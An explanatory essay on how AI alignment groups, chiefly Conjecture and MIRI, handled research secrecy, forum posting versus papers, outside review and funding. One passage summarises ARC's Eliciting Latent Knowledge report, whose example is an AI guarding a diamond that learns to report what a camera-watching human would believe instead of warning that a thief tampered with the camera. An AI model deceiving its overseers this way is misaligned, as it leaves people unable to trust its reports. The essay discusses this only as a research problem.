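Multiplying the probabilities assumes that each person's discretion is independent of everyone else's, which is unlikely among colleagues who share an office, the same training and the same attitude to secrecy. If all 30 were careful or all 30 were careless, the chance of no leak at 95% reliability would be 95%. The true figure probably lies between 21% and 95%, so the calculation is likely to be too pessimistic for any given level of individual reliability. The reliability levels are only illustrations, and they have no time limit, although the policy noted that people can keep a secret for a month more easily than for ten years.

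The calculation also does not quite show what siloing achieves. Suppose Conjecture divided the 30 people into six groups of five and gave each group a different secret, which each member had a 95% chance of keeping. Any particular secret would then have a 77% chance of staying safe, compared with 21% if all 30 people knew it. But the chance that all six stayed safe would still be 21%, because any of the 30 people could talk. Siloing means that one indiscreet person can give away only one secret instead of six, though it does little to reduce the chance that something gets out.

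### Objections to the policy

When Conjecture posted the policy on LessWrong, a commenter from Lightcone, which runs the site, called it thoughtful but found parts of it worrying. The commenter disliked unanimous decisions in any organization that has to move fast and would have preferred one person to own each decision. The commenter thought consulting outsiders was worse, since a decision that should take days can easily take months. The commenter suggested asking the outsiders to promise an answer within a month, and giving Leahy deadlines too: the same day for a question about sharing private information, two days for adding a collaborator to a secret, and five working days for a change of level. Without such deadlines, the commenter argued, a team might give up on showing its work to useful people because the coordinator was always busy.

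Conjecture had partly answered this in the policy. It wrote that the process takes time for the employee at the informal gathering, and that this is "a feature and not a bug". That makes sense for a conversation that could give away a dangerous idea in a minute, but it is a weaker defense when a team has finished work it believes is safe and is waiting for people with other jobs to read it.

Another reader noticed that a secret becomes harder to declassify as more people learn it, because all of them must agree. The reader thought this was a minor bug and suggested that the number of votes needed should grow more slowly than the group. If each member independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, a team of three will approve a release about 86% of the time, and a group of 30 only 21% of the time. The chance of a leak also rises with each added member, so the rule is strictest for the secrets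 that are most likely to have leaked already.

A more serious objection concerned Leahy's own position as the only person with access to every project. The Lightcone commenter expected him to find it hard to think about strategy when he could not discuss the whole picture with anyone, and proposed that two people should know everything. Conjecture had presented the arrangement as an advantage, because whoever runs the company should know what it is and is not working on. It also had a line of succession from Leahy to Alfour, then Black, then a colleague named Adam, but a successor would get full access only after taking over, so Leahy still could not discuss the whole picture with any of them.

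Critics later added that employees who cannot see most of the work cannot tell whether their company is making AI more dangerous. A second fully informed person would not solve that problem, and outside reviewers would solve only part of it, because they would see a project only when its team wanted to publish. The policy also offered no protection against the company itself, because it was an internal document that the founders had written and could presumably have rewritten.

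One reader wanted a test for deciding whether an idea is dangerous. Apart from the five examples, Conjecture had described a process and left the judgment to Leahy and the project leads. It planned to write better guidelines after trying the policy for some months.

Conjecture published the policy partly so that other groups would adopt similar ones, which would let them exchange secrets with more confidence. Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) reported that many people had been supportive in conversation, but that no other organization had publicly committed to a similar policy and Conjecture knew of only one that had privately set one up. It also noted that other developers were releasing more capable systems and showed no sign of slowing down.

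### Short posts and less polish

Conjecture's first forum posts were long and careful. One proposed that polytopes, regions in the space of a neural network's internal activity, are a better unit for interpreting the network than single neurons, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Another, *Simulators*, offered a new way to think about models like GPT.

In its November 2022 retrospective, Conjecture judged that most of its efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". It said the polytope work had negligible practical use so far and that the team had spent too long polishing it. It also said that *Simulators* was popular but had taken months, and that experienced researchers had not found it helpful.

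Conjecture's leaders wrote that they had "overinvested in legibility and polish". Legibility here means how easily outsiders, especially funders, could follow and assess the work. The leaders said they had overestimated how much this would help them raise money, and had spent a few months fitting their research to what funders could follow. They had also been afraid of embarrassing themselves. They now planned to publish faster and release more work that was imperfect or "sometimes even stupid", so that they would get criticism sooner, but they would keep dangerous information siloed. They had also learned from other interpretability researchers that a lot of knowledge lay in short experiments that nobody had written up, and they urged other groups to post such results.

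Conjecture's secrecy levels and informal publishing are more compatible than they might seem. Once a team has established that a result is safe to share, it has little reason to wait for a finished paper. But speed makes the safety check more important, because a team that publishes rough work every few weeks has less time to notice how a result might be used. Conjecture was asking researchers to be quick and uninhibited about public projects and very cautious about everything else, so it needed to classify each project correctly at the start.

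The pace of posting did pick up. GreaterWrong's *Conjecture org*, a list of LessWrong posts connected with the company, shows three in nine days: the retrospective on 23 November, *Searching for Search* on 28 November and *Re-Examining LayerNorm* on 1 December. Some later posts were very short. *Human decision processes are not well factored*, from February 2023, takes about two minutes to read, and a survey of staff views on AGI and human extinction takes three.

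Conjecture's informal approach also helped at least one researcher start posting. In *Intellectual progress in 2022* (2023), a researcher who worked on interpretability at Conjecture described having wanted to post ideas on LessWrong for years but "always being too intimidated to do so", and now posting regularly. Critics thought that Conjecture had set its bar for publishing too low and that many of its posts were hard to evaluate. They wanted more legible posts than the company had promised.

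### Cognitive emulation

In February 2023 Leahy and Alfour announced that Conjecture would build systems that reason in ways people can follow, instead of trying to interpret whatever a large model had learned. Conjecture called this new direction cognitive emulation, or CoEm. The explainer *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* uses the example of chess, where a successful system would be good at the game for the same reasons that people are.

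Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* contrasts its approach with what it calls the risky default path, in which a developer trains one superintelligent model as the core of a system, makes it as general and powerful as possible, and gives it open access to tools. Conjecture wanted to build AI out of components, use language models sparingly, and train those models for specific, predictable tasks. It planned to start by automating real pieces of work, then move on to harder ones.

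Conjecture's founders did not claim that cognitive emulation would solve alignment. *Cognitive Emulation* says that such systems could not be left unsupervised to pursue humanity's best interests. It argues that they would be safe because their design would keep them within roughly human limits, where people's ordinary ways of understanding and checking them still work. People could then use them to speed up research on aligning more powerful AI.

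Conjecture said little in public about how to make a system capable enough to do this without its reasoning becoming alien again. Readers asked for a concrete research path and for the strategic assumptions behind the plan. LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* lists a separate post by two outsiders, *Questions about Conjecture's CoEm proposal*. In mid-2023 critics complained that they could not evaluate the agenda because Conjecture was withholding details under its infohazard policy, and that it had not answered commenters.

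Conjecture objected that the critics had not engaged with its current direction. The critics replied that little public information about it was available. Conjecture offered to debate anyone about its strategy and research agenda, but a debate is a poor substitute for a technical description if the company cannot reveal its technique.

Conjecture had a plausible reason for secrecy, since a working method for assembling modest models into something as capable as a person would interest every company trying to build AGI. But the critics had suggested a compromise of showing the details to a few trusted researchers, and Conjecture's private level existed for this sort of sharing. If Conjecture did share them, it does not seem to have published any outsider's assessment.

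### Conjecture's later years

Conjecture spent much of 2022 seeking money from funders who cared about alignment, and later decided that it should have started on products and commercial investors sooner. In early 2023 it released Verbalize, an automatic transcription service. Many of the people behind its public research left. The two who wrote *Simulators* under the shared pseudonym janus left in late 2022. Several interpretability researchers followed after the company turned to cognitive emulation, including Lee Sharkey, who was lead author on a post about sparse autoencoders, a method for separating the concepts mixed together inside a network.

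Conjecture also stopped growing. In *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) counted 20 people, slightly fewer than outsiders had counted the previous summer. He wrote that the company had built state-of-the-art language models, run and broken supercomputers, and advised politicians. In December 2024, Leahy and Alfour (2024) set out plans for 2025 and beyond in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*. They now wrote about the software industry as much as alignment, and warned of a future full of "terrible AI slop" and broken cybersecurity.

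In March 2026 Leahy announced that the project was coming to an end. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit he had already been advising, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. In June 2026 Conjecture's home page still described a dedicated team building language models and cognitive emulation.

The forum posts and the text of the policy are still online. Conjecture does not seem to have published a fuller account of how the policy worked in practice, such as how many projects were secret, whether anything leaked, or whether the trusted outsiders ever voted on a release. In 2022, one reader asked for a follow-up after six months, but noted that an honest report might itself leak something. It is also unclear what happened to the secret work when the company wound down. Its rules required every project member to agree to a release, and by then many of the researchers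 had left.

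## The case for forum posts over papers

Many alignment researchers who aren't trying to keep their work secret also write forum posts instead of papers, because they think turning a post into a paper takes more effort than it is worth. Someone could agree with them and still think MIRI and Conjecture were wrong to keep research secret.

### Speed

A researcher can get comments on a forum post within days of finishing it. Journals and conferences usually take months, and one participant in a forum discussion of peer review wrote that people regard a four-month turnaround as good. Another commenter, who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong, called waiting for reviewers "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas" in reply to David Krueger's *Publish or perish* (2023), a post urging alignment researchers to write for academics. The commenter added that somebody had proposed forum-style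 publishing for neuroscience in about 2003, partly to give reviewers credit, and thought that only habit kept the field from adopting it.

The people who built the Alignment Forum had reasoned similarly. They wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but that a website could offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". Delay is especially harmful if, as Soares suspected, researchers have to resolve some confusions before they can start on others. If review took four months for each of ten such steps, it would add more than three years.

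That sum wrongly assumes, at least in machine learning, that nobody uses a result until reviewers have approved it. Researchers put a preprint online, others build on it at once, and the conference version follows. A commenter on *The case for a journal of AI alignment* opposed starting a journal partly because preprints and conference talks already let people iterate quickly. Compared with a preprint, a post therefore saves little waiting and mostly saves labor.

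### The labor of writing a paper

Forum users disagree about how much work it takes to put a post on arXiv. One argued in a LessWrong post that people should put more of their posts there, and that submission could take less than an hour if the post already looked like a research article. Others answered that arXiv's moderators did not want forum posts, and one suspected that a piece with less than about 100 hours of research behind it was a poor fit. David Manheim had helped turn informal alignment work into two preprints, one about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim for it. Both needed a lot of rewriting and expansion, but he thought the effort was clearly worthwhile.

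Steven Byrnes, who studies the risks of a future AI that would learn roughly as the human brain does, chose forum posts over papers. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) says he began working on the subject in 2019, when he blogged about it as a hobby. He still posts his yearly review on the forums. In the discussion of Krueger's post, he said that he had written no peer-reviewed papers on alignment in two years of full-time work and had no immediate plans to. He estimated that, for some people and projects, getting results into a machine learning conference would halve the time left for research and for explaining it to other alignment researchers. He added that the loss could be much greater if trying to publish there also affected what they chose to work on.

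The halving is a guess, but the worry about choosing problems is harder to dismiss. A researcher who needs a paper accepted by a certain date has a reason to pick a question that will produce one. Manheim replied that it is also easy for researchers to think they are making progress when reviewers would quickly show that their work is incomplete or repeats something they had never read. He found that writing for reviewers made him think more clearly. So some of the work a forum post saves would have improved the research.

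### Reaching the people who work on the problem

The extra labor is worth it if a paper reaches people whom a post would miss. Ben Pace doubted that MIRI's papers had reached such people. In a discussion in late 2019 about donating to the institute, he recalled that its researchers had written "a ton of formal-looking papers" for the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, in case a field suddenly formed around them. He said hardly anybody read them or built on them. He had spent years trying to follow MIRI's work and thought most of that time had been wasted. He finally understood the broader picture when he read *Embedded Agency*, a series of illustrated forum posts by Garrabrant and Abram Demski about agents that are part of the world they reason about.

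Pace also thought that universities had few experts on the problem to reach. Academia seemed to him "terribly slow and confused about the problem", and he thought it might stay that way because researchers are bad at arguing that their own field should not exist while its research is going well. AI researchers would have to do something like this, he wrote, to conclude that AGI is catastrophic by default. When MIRI was publishing openly, the people he remembered engaging with its work were LessWrong users such as Paul Christiano, Wei Dai and Stuart Armstrong, who would presumably have read a post just as readily.

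This is only Pace's recollection, and he works on a forum. He also said *Embedded Agency* came from further progress, which Garrabrant and Demski then turned into an explanation he could follow. MIRI's earlier papers may have failed because the researchers did not yet understand their own ideas well enough to explain them in any format. Academic interest has also changed since 2015, as has where the work happens. According to Transformer, safety research is increasingly done by AI companies and nonprofits that can move faster than universities. Their staff need journal articles less than professors do, though they can read preprints as easily as posts.

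Byrnes reaches academics without writing papers. He writes some posts for neuroscientists, leaving out other fields' jargon, and emails researchers whose work he discusses to ask for comments before he publishes. He was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have if he had spent the same hours on journal articles. Researchers sometimes tell him, he said, that he may be the first person to read their peer-reviewed paper in detail, apart from close collaborators and the referees. Manheim thought this worked because Byrnes was "very unusually proactive" and had a doctorate. A beginner who sends strangers links to blog posts is likely to have a harder time.

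### Results that fit no venue

Even a researcher who is willing to write papers may have nowhere suitable to send them. Soares wrote that the value of MIRI's deconfusion work had to be judged mostly from abstract arguments, "supported only weakly" by demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible. Suppose a team reports that it used to be confused about optimization and can now ask a better question. It has no benchmark score and perhaps no theorem, so reviewers at an AI conference are unlikely to know how to judge the work. The team could present a by-product, such as an algorithm, as its main contribution, but then readers may think the algorithm is the point. Readers could misunderstand logical induction in this way, because its algorithm mattered little to Soares.

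However, philosophers regularly publish work that clarifies concepts, and by late 2019 MIRI's work on decision theory had appeared in a prestigious philosophy journal. The lack of a venue is therefore mainly a problem for conceptual work meant to reach people who build AI.

The problem was still there in 2026. In March a group announced in *An alignment journal* that it was preparing a peer-reviewed journal for foundational work that existing outlets underserve. In April the organizers followed this with a second post under the title *An alignment journal*, which explained what they thought was wrong with each of the alternatives:

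| Where to publish | What the organizers thought was wrong |
|---|---|
| Traditional journals | Slow, expensive and conservative, and often unfamiliar with alignment research |
| Machine learning conferences | Too much weight on short-term capabilities, with rushed and poorly motivated reviewers |
| Workshops | Weak quality filters, high costs of attending, and no formal publication for an author's career |
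| Preprints, organizations' own reports and forums | Very fast, but with deep expert review only for the most popular work |

The organizers planned to pay reviewers about $500 to $2,000 per paper, with a bonus for finishing early. Under one proposed scale, a reviewer would earn $600 for an ordinary review of a 20-page paper delivered within three weeks. One reviewer would also write a short public account of the paper's strengths, its weaknesses, and who should read it. The organizers wanted to announce submissions on the Alignment Forum and elsewhere so that researchers could volunteer to review them. When they tried reviewer-written abstracts at ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference, they expected disputes with the papers' authors but had very few.

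A journal like this could publish finished conceptual work quickly, which would weaken the case for leaving such work on a forum. It would be much less useful for a two-page note about a failed experiment.

### Early criticism

A reader who spots a mistake in a half-finished idea can save its author months of work. Peer reviewers usually see a project only when it is finished, and other readers rarely see their reviews. The former neuroscientist who complained about the slowness of peer review also pointed out that experts discuss journal articles in private, whereas everybody can read the comments on a forum post.

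This only helps if somebody competent replies. In the same discussion of peer review, another participant thought that forum commenters were not very good at engaging with the details of posts, and that the typical commenter did not know enough machine learning to judge a technical paper. But few academic reviewers are experts in alignment. An author may therefore have to choose between forum readers who understand why the question matters and reviewers who will check the experiment. The forum is probably the better choice for a new concept, while a claim that depends on measurements needs people who will go through the method.

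### Preliminary and negative results

Conjecture's posts led to a long argument about how finished research should be before publication. In 2023 an anonymous group complained in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* that most of the company's posts fell below the standard of a conference paper. Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, replied that they were never meant to meet it. As he understood it, Conjecture had started a new research sprint every two weeks or so, written up what it found, and moved on if the results were not promising enough. Most of the posts included a warning that the findings were preliminary. He thought it was good that alignment researchers were willing to break academic norms this way, because others could use and criticize the work sooner.

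Hobbhahn described this as hits-based research, in which most attempts fail and a few large successes justify the rest. If critics punish a team for every miss, he argued, researchers will choose small and safe projects, and "alignment just becomes academia 2.0". His example was Conjecture's posts on singular value decomposition and sparse coding, two mathematical ways of breaking the contents of a neural network into simpler parts. Several independent researchers he knew had changed direction because of them, and he estimated that such work took about three people two weeks.

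The critics answered that the downsides of the failed attempts had to count too. They said they would welcome rigorous negative results that saved other researchers from dead ends, but Conjecture's preliminary findings had generally not changed their views much. Hobbhahn himself did not find the company's output so far especially impressive, but he defended its response to its early failures, which was to work faster and try more ideas.

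When a team spends two weeks on an idea and gets nowhere, it has shown that the idea does not work easily, which is useful to know. Readers can ask the team what went wrong before trying something similar. But a casual report of failure may also put people off an idea that needed another month, and readers can't judge this if the post leaves out how hard the team tried. Forums remove the pressure to report only successes, but writing an informative report of a failure still takes some of the care that forum posts were supposed to make unnecessary.

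### The Alignment Research Center and Anthropic

Some groups have taken great care over work they released informally. In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, released its report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* as an online document and announced it on the Alignment Forum. The report, by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, is about one problem, how to get an AI to tell people what it knows when their own observations may mislead them. In the main example, an AI guards a diamond that people watch through a camera. If a thief tampers with the camera, the diamond may still appear to be there. People want the AI to warn them, but in training it may have learned to report whatever a person looking at the screen would believe.

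The three researchers proposed a series of training methods and looked for a situation in which each would fail. They ran no experiments and did not solve the problem, so the report would have been an unusual conference paper. ARC then offered prizes for better proposals and received nearly 200 of them in early 2022. The anonymous critics who were hard on Conjecture's informal posts considered this report, which had not gone through peer review, clearer and more insightful than *Simulators*.

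Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, publishes much of its research on the inner workings of language models on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, which it started in December 2021. The site carries long articles with interactive diagrams, as well as brief updates that the team asks readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. The team invited outside researchers to comment on *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of how networks represent more features than they have neurons, and published their comments and replications with the article. This provided some of the checking a journal would have arranged, although Anthropic chose who did it. Anthropic could also count on people reading its articles wherever it published them, but an unknown researcher posting on a forum cannot.

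### Posting now and writing the paper later

A researcher who posts an idea can still write the paper afterwards, using readers' comments. Manheim suggested putting a preprint on arXiv, sending it to a journal for feedback, and then deciding whether to finish the publication process. Another commenter on *Publish or perish* wondered whether someone could convert the best forum posts into papers as a job, since a specialist would have to learn the formatting rules only once.

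Most of the arguments for posting are about what to do first, and are consistent with writing a paper later. But once the people a researcher talks to have read the post, the researcher gains less from writing the paper, and the next problem is usually more interesting. Soares's promised paper on tiling agents shows how easily such papers get delayed. One commenter on Krueger's post believed that forum researchers sincerely thought papers were not worth the effort, but wanted more of them to publish anyway. The commenter wrote that the plan had always been to do the research first and tell the world when the time was right, and "now we are out of time so the time is right".

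## The case for publishing: outside checking, funding and recruitment

A group that says it is preventing a future disaster is hard to judge by results, because if the disaster never comes, nobody can easily tell whether the group helped. Meanwhile, it asks for money, staff and trust, and research is most of what it can show in return. People who want alignment organizations to publish argue that these groups owe outsiders work they can check, cite and build on.

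A donor who worked in finance applied this argument to MIRI before the 2018 policy. Each December the donor published a long review of AI safety organizations to help others decide where to give. In 2017 MIRI listed posts on an agent foundations forum among its major achievements of the year, including some that posed and then solved a problem about agents that can model each other. The donor was unsure how much credit to give MIRI for these posts. The donor accepted that the academic process was inefficient and that MIRI existed partly to do what universities could not, but argued that MIRI still needed to write up its results as papers. Outsiders would otherwise find them extremely hard to evaluate, which the donor called "bad both for potential funders and for people wishing to enter the field".

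Judged on its papers alone, MIRI had a worse year in 2017 than in 2016. If its forum posts counted as finished work, it looked much more productive and might even have been speeding up. Someone with enough time and mathematical knowledge could have settled the question by reading the posts, but most donors have to rely on someone else to do that.

Publishing allows this kind of checking but doesn't guarantee it. The same donor thought conventional peer review was extremely bad at dealing with poor AI safety research, and complained that many papers amounted to "just use ML to learn ethics".

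### A regular donor stops giving

MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy a month before the 2018 review came out. The donor had given to MIRI for years and considered its work groundbreaking and hard to replace. But the donor compared each organization's output with its budget, and MIRI had published very little that year. The donor had expected MIRI to do secret research alongside its existing programs and was surprised that nearly everything would now be secret.

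Donors who give to anyone who says their work is important and has to be secret will sooner or later pay a charlatan, but donors who refuse give researchers a financial reason to disclose dangerous ideas. The donor did not want to put that pressure on MIRI, and agreed that its work was exactly the kind that might need extreme secrecy. But MIRI's silence could also mean that its researchers had nothing worth publishing, enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or were even hiding misconduct. The donor did not accuse MIRI of any of this but could not rule it out from outside, and pointed out that talented people have often spent years in isolation on pointless work.

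Secret results can also get lost. The donor knew that in 2010 MIRI had decided not to publish something for similar reasons. As far as the donor knew, MIRI had never released it, and perhaps everyone had forgotten it.

The donor also worried that secrecy would slow the field's growth. Interesting problems attract people to a subject, and solutions attract more by giving it credibility and prestige. If MIRI hid its best solutions, alignment would look unproductive to talented students choosing what to work on.

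One remedy would be to fund only researchers whose moral code donors understood and trusted completely, but the donor did not think MIRI, or many other organizations, met this standard. A more practical idea was for large donors to read the secret work and vouch for it to small donors. The donor added that if MIRI was already doing this, it had not disclosed it.

The donor concluded in the review that they could not give to MIRI "in good faith" without more disclosure. They put this conclusion in a simple letter-substitution code so that readers would form their own view first. The donor made the same decision in 2019. MIRI's large budget was another reason both times, so secrecy alone may not have been decisive.

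In the 2019 review, the donor also described a mistake that outside critics had caught. Two academic philosophers had written about functional decision theory, MIRI's account of rational choice. The donor thought their objections to the theory rather missed the mark, but was convinced by their argument that MIRI's researchers had not properly understood the academic work they were criticizing. The donor suspected that secrecy had since made MIRI's isolation from academic work worse. The philosophers could find the problem only because MIRI had published the theory.

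### Ben Pace's reply

Ben Pace, who had endorsed giving to MIRI for years, replied to the 2019 review. He said he had never relied on outside experts to vouch for the institute. He trusted it because its general reasoning seemed coherent to him and had led it to recognize the danger of AI. He also did not think anyone had checked its research much more closely when it was open. Paul Christiano and Wei Dai had read it and said they did not see why it would work, but Pace thought they probably could not have proved that it would fail.

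He also doubted that MIRI was hiding a lack of results, because it had been careful about disclosure before when it did have results, as with logical induction. Pace also cited Soares's solution to the tiling agents problem, but it was still unpublished, so anyone outside MIRI had to take Soares's word for it.

Pace found it funny that the donor worried in one paragraph that MIRI had no good research and in the next that it was hiding the best research. But the two worries are compatible, because someone who cannot see the work has to allow for both possibilities. If MIRI is hiding little of value, donors are wasting their money, and if it is hiding a lot, newcomers are missing the work most likely to interest them.

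They also disagreed about how far to believe what MIRI said about itself. In its fundraising post that December, MIRI (2019) quoted Soares as saying that he felt less confused each week but was disappointed by how slow progress had been, and had expected more exciting results sooner. The donor gave this statement little weight, because organizations differ mostly in how optimistic or salesy they are about their own work. Pace thought a cheerful report would have been more worrying, since a somewhat negative one is not an obvious way to mislead donors.

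MIRI's conduct the following year supports Pace's view of its honesty. In December 2020 MIRI (2020) told its supporters that the 2017 research push had largely failed, and Soares admitted that he did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. But donors had to wait for MIRI to tell them, because nobody outside could read the research and reach that conclusion sooner. By then MIRI had spent about $17 million in three years on all its activities. Outside readers might also have helped work out why the push failed.

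Pace defended parts of the policy, but he thought it was unhelpful for recruitment and "pretty bad from the perspective of public discourse". He wrote that most people working on these risks had noticed the good reasons for secrecy but were not planning how public discussion would continue once they stopped saying what they thought. He expected this to damage long-term coordination. Much of his information about MIRI came from its annual reports and its few explicit results, and he wanted it to write up at least a few clear results over the next few years. He said that without Soares's statement, he would have had to start acting as though a large part of MIRI did not exist, because he might otherwise plan around its work for about five years and then learn that the researchers had long since come to think it was doomed.

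### Open Philanthropy's evaluations

When Pace said that few outsiders had checked MIRI's work, another commenter reminded him of an exception. In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed the institute's research at length before deciding how much to give. It asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, with some preference for work by newer staff, so that it could judge what an additional researcher might contribute. Two of its four technical advisers examined each of the four results that existed in writing, and it commissioned further reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a program officer there, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it might make AI safer.

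The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for one paper on a system that reasons about its own computations. They disagreed sharply about another paper. After discussing the results with its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the work to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if developers built transformative AI with deep learning within 20 years.

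MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If MIRI was right, the poor verdict is weak evidence about its progress, and papers alone were probably not enough to judge this kind of research, even for paid experts. Christiano had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that this might be because he understood the problems better.

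The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI considered more impressive than its older work. MIRI had not yet written it up when Open Philanthropy was commissioning outside reviews. It asked Open Philanthropy to keep the result confidential, so no outside academic assessed it. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation and wrote reviews.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, partly because it was unsure of its verdict and partly to recognize MIRI's early work explaining the alignment problem. It also wanted to compensate MIRI for the staff time the evaluation had taken. It warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support beyond two or three years without a stronger case that the research was valuable.

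MIRI released the logical induction paper that September, and a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety reviewed it very positively. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) that it had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It was now more confident that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, although its advisers' opinions still left it skeptical on balance. It gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before.

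This is the best evidence that a paper brought MIRI money, but it involves only one paper and one enthusiastic reader. Open Philanthropy also gave another reason for the increase. By then it had made more grants in AI safety and worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI. A confidential draft might also have impressed the same reader. But Open Philanthropy had already struggled to find suitable people to judge MIRI's work, and keeping a result confidential makes that search harder. Pace wanted MIRI to write up a few more results, partly because Open Philanthropy had a low opinion of MIRI's work before the paper.

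### The critique of Conjecture's research

Nobody outside MIRI could criticize its secret research in detail. Conjecture's posts were public, so the anonymous group that criticized the company in 2023 could describe the posts' faults at length. The critics later clarified that they considered a workshop paper a fair comparison, since it needs technical research of its own but less novelty than a full conference paper. They thought all of Conjecture's public research combined would not have met that standard.

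The critics complained that Conjecture often left its assumptions unclear and did not say how strongly it believed a hypothesis or what evidence it had. They thought the evidence it did give was cherry-picked, and said it tended to report isolated observations without testing them in other settings or building on them. *Simulators*, for example, ends with speculation that a model would simply be superintelligent if it took on the character of a superintelligent AI. The critics said this would be significant if true, but Conjecture had stated it fairly confidently without a rigorous argument or an experiment. They thought the rest of the post was helpful, particularly to newcomers, though most researchers working on aligning language models were already thinking along similar lines.

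The critics compared Conjecture with Redwood Research, an AI safety group with a similar budget and staff size that had also hired mostly people without machine learning research experience. They considered two of Redwood's papers on interpreting neural networks more novel and rigorous than Conjecture's best posts. Conjecture had no peer-reviewed articles. The critics advised it to review work internally before releasing it and to turn its most insightful projects into conference-level papers, with help from more experienced researchers.

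Marius Hobbhahn, who had defended Conjecture's quick, preliminary posts, also argued that funders should judge a group mainly by its process if it is pursuing rare successes. He said ARC had published little beyond some good ways of framing the problem, but he believed in it because its way of working made sense. Another commenter asked how anyone could decide what to fund on this basis, and whether funders had to pay any stranger who claimed to be taking long shots. The critics added that Christiano had produced important work before he founded ARC, while Conjecture's leaders had no comparable record. They were willing to give promising researchers time to explore, but thought $10 million and a team of about twenty was a lot to support on speculation.

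This exchange makes the case for publishing stronger for a new group than for an established one. Christiano could ask funders for patience because they had read his earlier research. Conjecture's leaders had little earlier alignment research to point to, so outsiders had to judge them by their current work, some of which was secret.

Conjecture called the critique a hit piece, but agreed that its research output had been weak and noted that it had already said so publicly. It also said that in August 2022 it had discussed its plans in confidence with the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker, and about 15 people who could recommend grants on the fund's behalf. Conjecture called these talks a deeper audit than almost any other AI safety organization had gone through. It believed the critics had broken that confidence by taking most of their material from the talks. The critics replied that more than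 90% of the critique came from public information and from views they had formed themselves.

Whoever was right, private checking has limits. The people in those discussions may have learned a great deal about Conjecture, but other donors and possible recruits could not see their conclusions. Private checking also depends on everyone keeping the discussions confidential, and a group that thinks somebody has broken that confidence will probably be more guarded next time. The critics' anonymity caused a similar problem because readers could not judge their expertise, but anyone could compare their claims about the research with Conjecture's posts.

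### MIRI's funding after 2018

MIRI had predicted that donors would find it harder to tell whether secret work deserved their money. Its largest donor nevertheless gave more after the policy than before it:

| Open Philanthropy award | Amount | Period | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Before the logical induction paper |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | A year after the paper |
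| February 2019 | $2,652,500, including money added in November 2019 | Two years | Three months after MIRI announced its policy |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Fifteen months after the announcement |

The awards made before the announcement total $4.25 million, and the two made after it total about $10.4 million. About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came through a partnership with Ben Delo, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, according to MIRI (2020). The 2020 grant and the second half of the 2019 grant together gave MIRI $4.38 million a year for two years.

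Open Philanthropy did not attribute this generosity to new research. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and had set the amount by combining a committee's judgments. It did not say whether any member had read the unpublished work, so the donor's idea of insiders who vouch for secret research may or may not describe what happened. Good Ventures explained the main part of the following year's grant in almost the same words in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*. Open Philanthropy had decided in 2017 that MIRI's work might turn out to be extremely valuable, and it could keep believing this without seeing more of the work. MIRI's logical induction paper had helped earn that trust, and an organization that had been secret from the start would have had no such paper to show.

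MIRI also came to depend more on Open Philanthropy. In 2017 Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. That November, MIRI told supporters that any increase would depend on raising enough elsewhere to keep Open Philanthropy's share at half or less. By 2020 the share was roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budget.

Funders other than Open Philanthropy gave MIRI little more than before. In 2016 MIRI expected $1.6 million to $2 million from them, which would have paid for nearly all its work that year. In 2020 it reported $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, and about $1.1 million from other contributors. The total was about $2 million, or up to $2.6 million if the $903,000 didn't include a late grant of $563,000 from the same fund. Meanwhile, MIRI's spending had grown roughly fourfold, to slightly above $7.4 million.

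This is what one would expect if secrecy put off donors who had no private contact with MIRI. But donors may also have thought that MIRI no longer needed their money. The donor who wrote the reviews gave this as part of the reason for stopping. MIRI also held no formal fundraiser in 2020, because it was still changing its research plans and already had strong support. No one can know what other funders would have given to a more open MIRI. Funding for AI safety was growing overall, and MIRI might have attracted foundations that never considered it if it had published several more papers like "Logical Induction".

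Conjecture had raised most of its money from investors. The critics reported that it later tried to raise more from funders concerned with alignment and largely failed, but they did not show that secrecy was the reason. More openness might not have helped, since the critics had a low opinion of the research Conjecture did publish.

### Recruitment

At the end of 2017, MIRI set out to hire about ten research staff in two years. By December 2019 it had added eight, with a ninth due in February, so it came close to its goal despite the secrecy. The ninth would bring the research team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial.

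These figures are a weaker test of the policy than they look. MIRI announced the policy almost halfway through the two years, and its hiring total does not separate people who joined before the announcement from those who joined after. Research staff also still published some work under their own names, so candidates had something to read.

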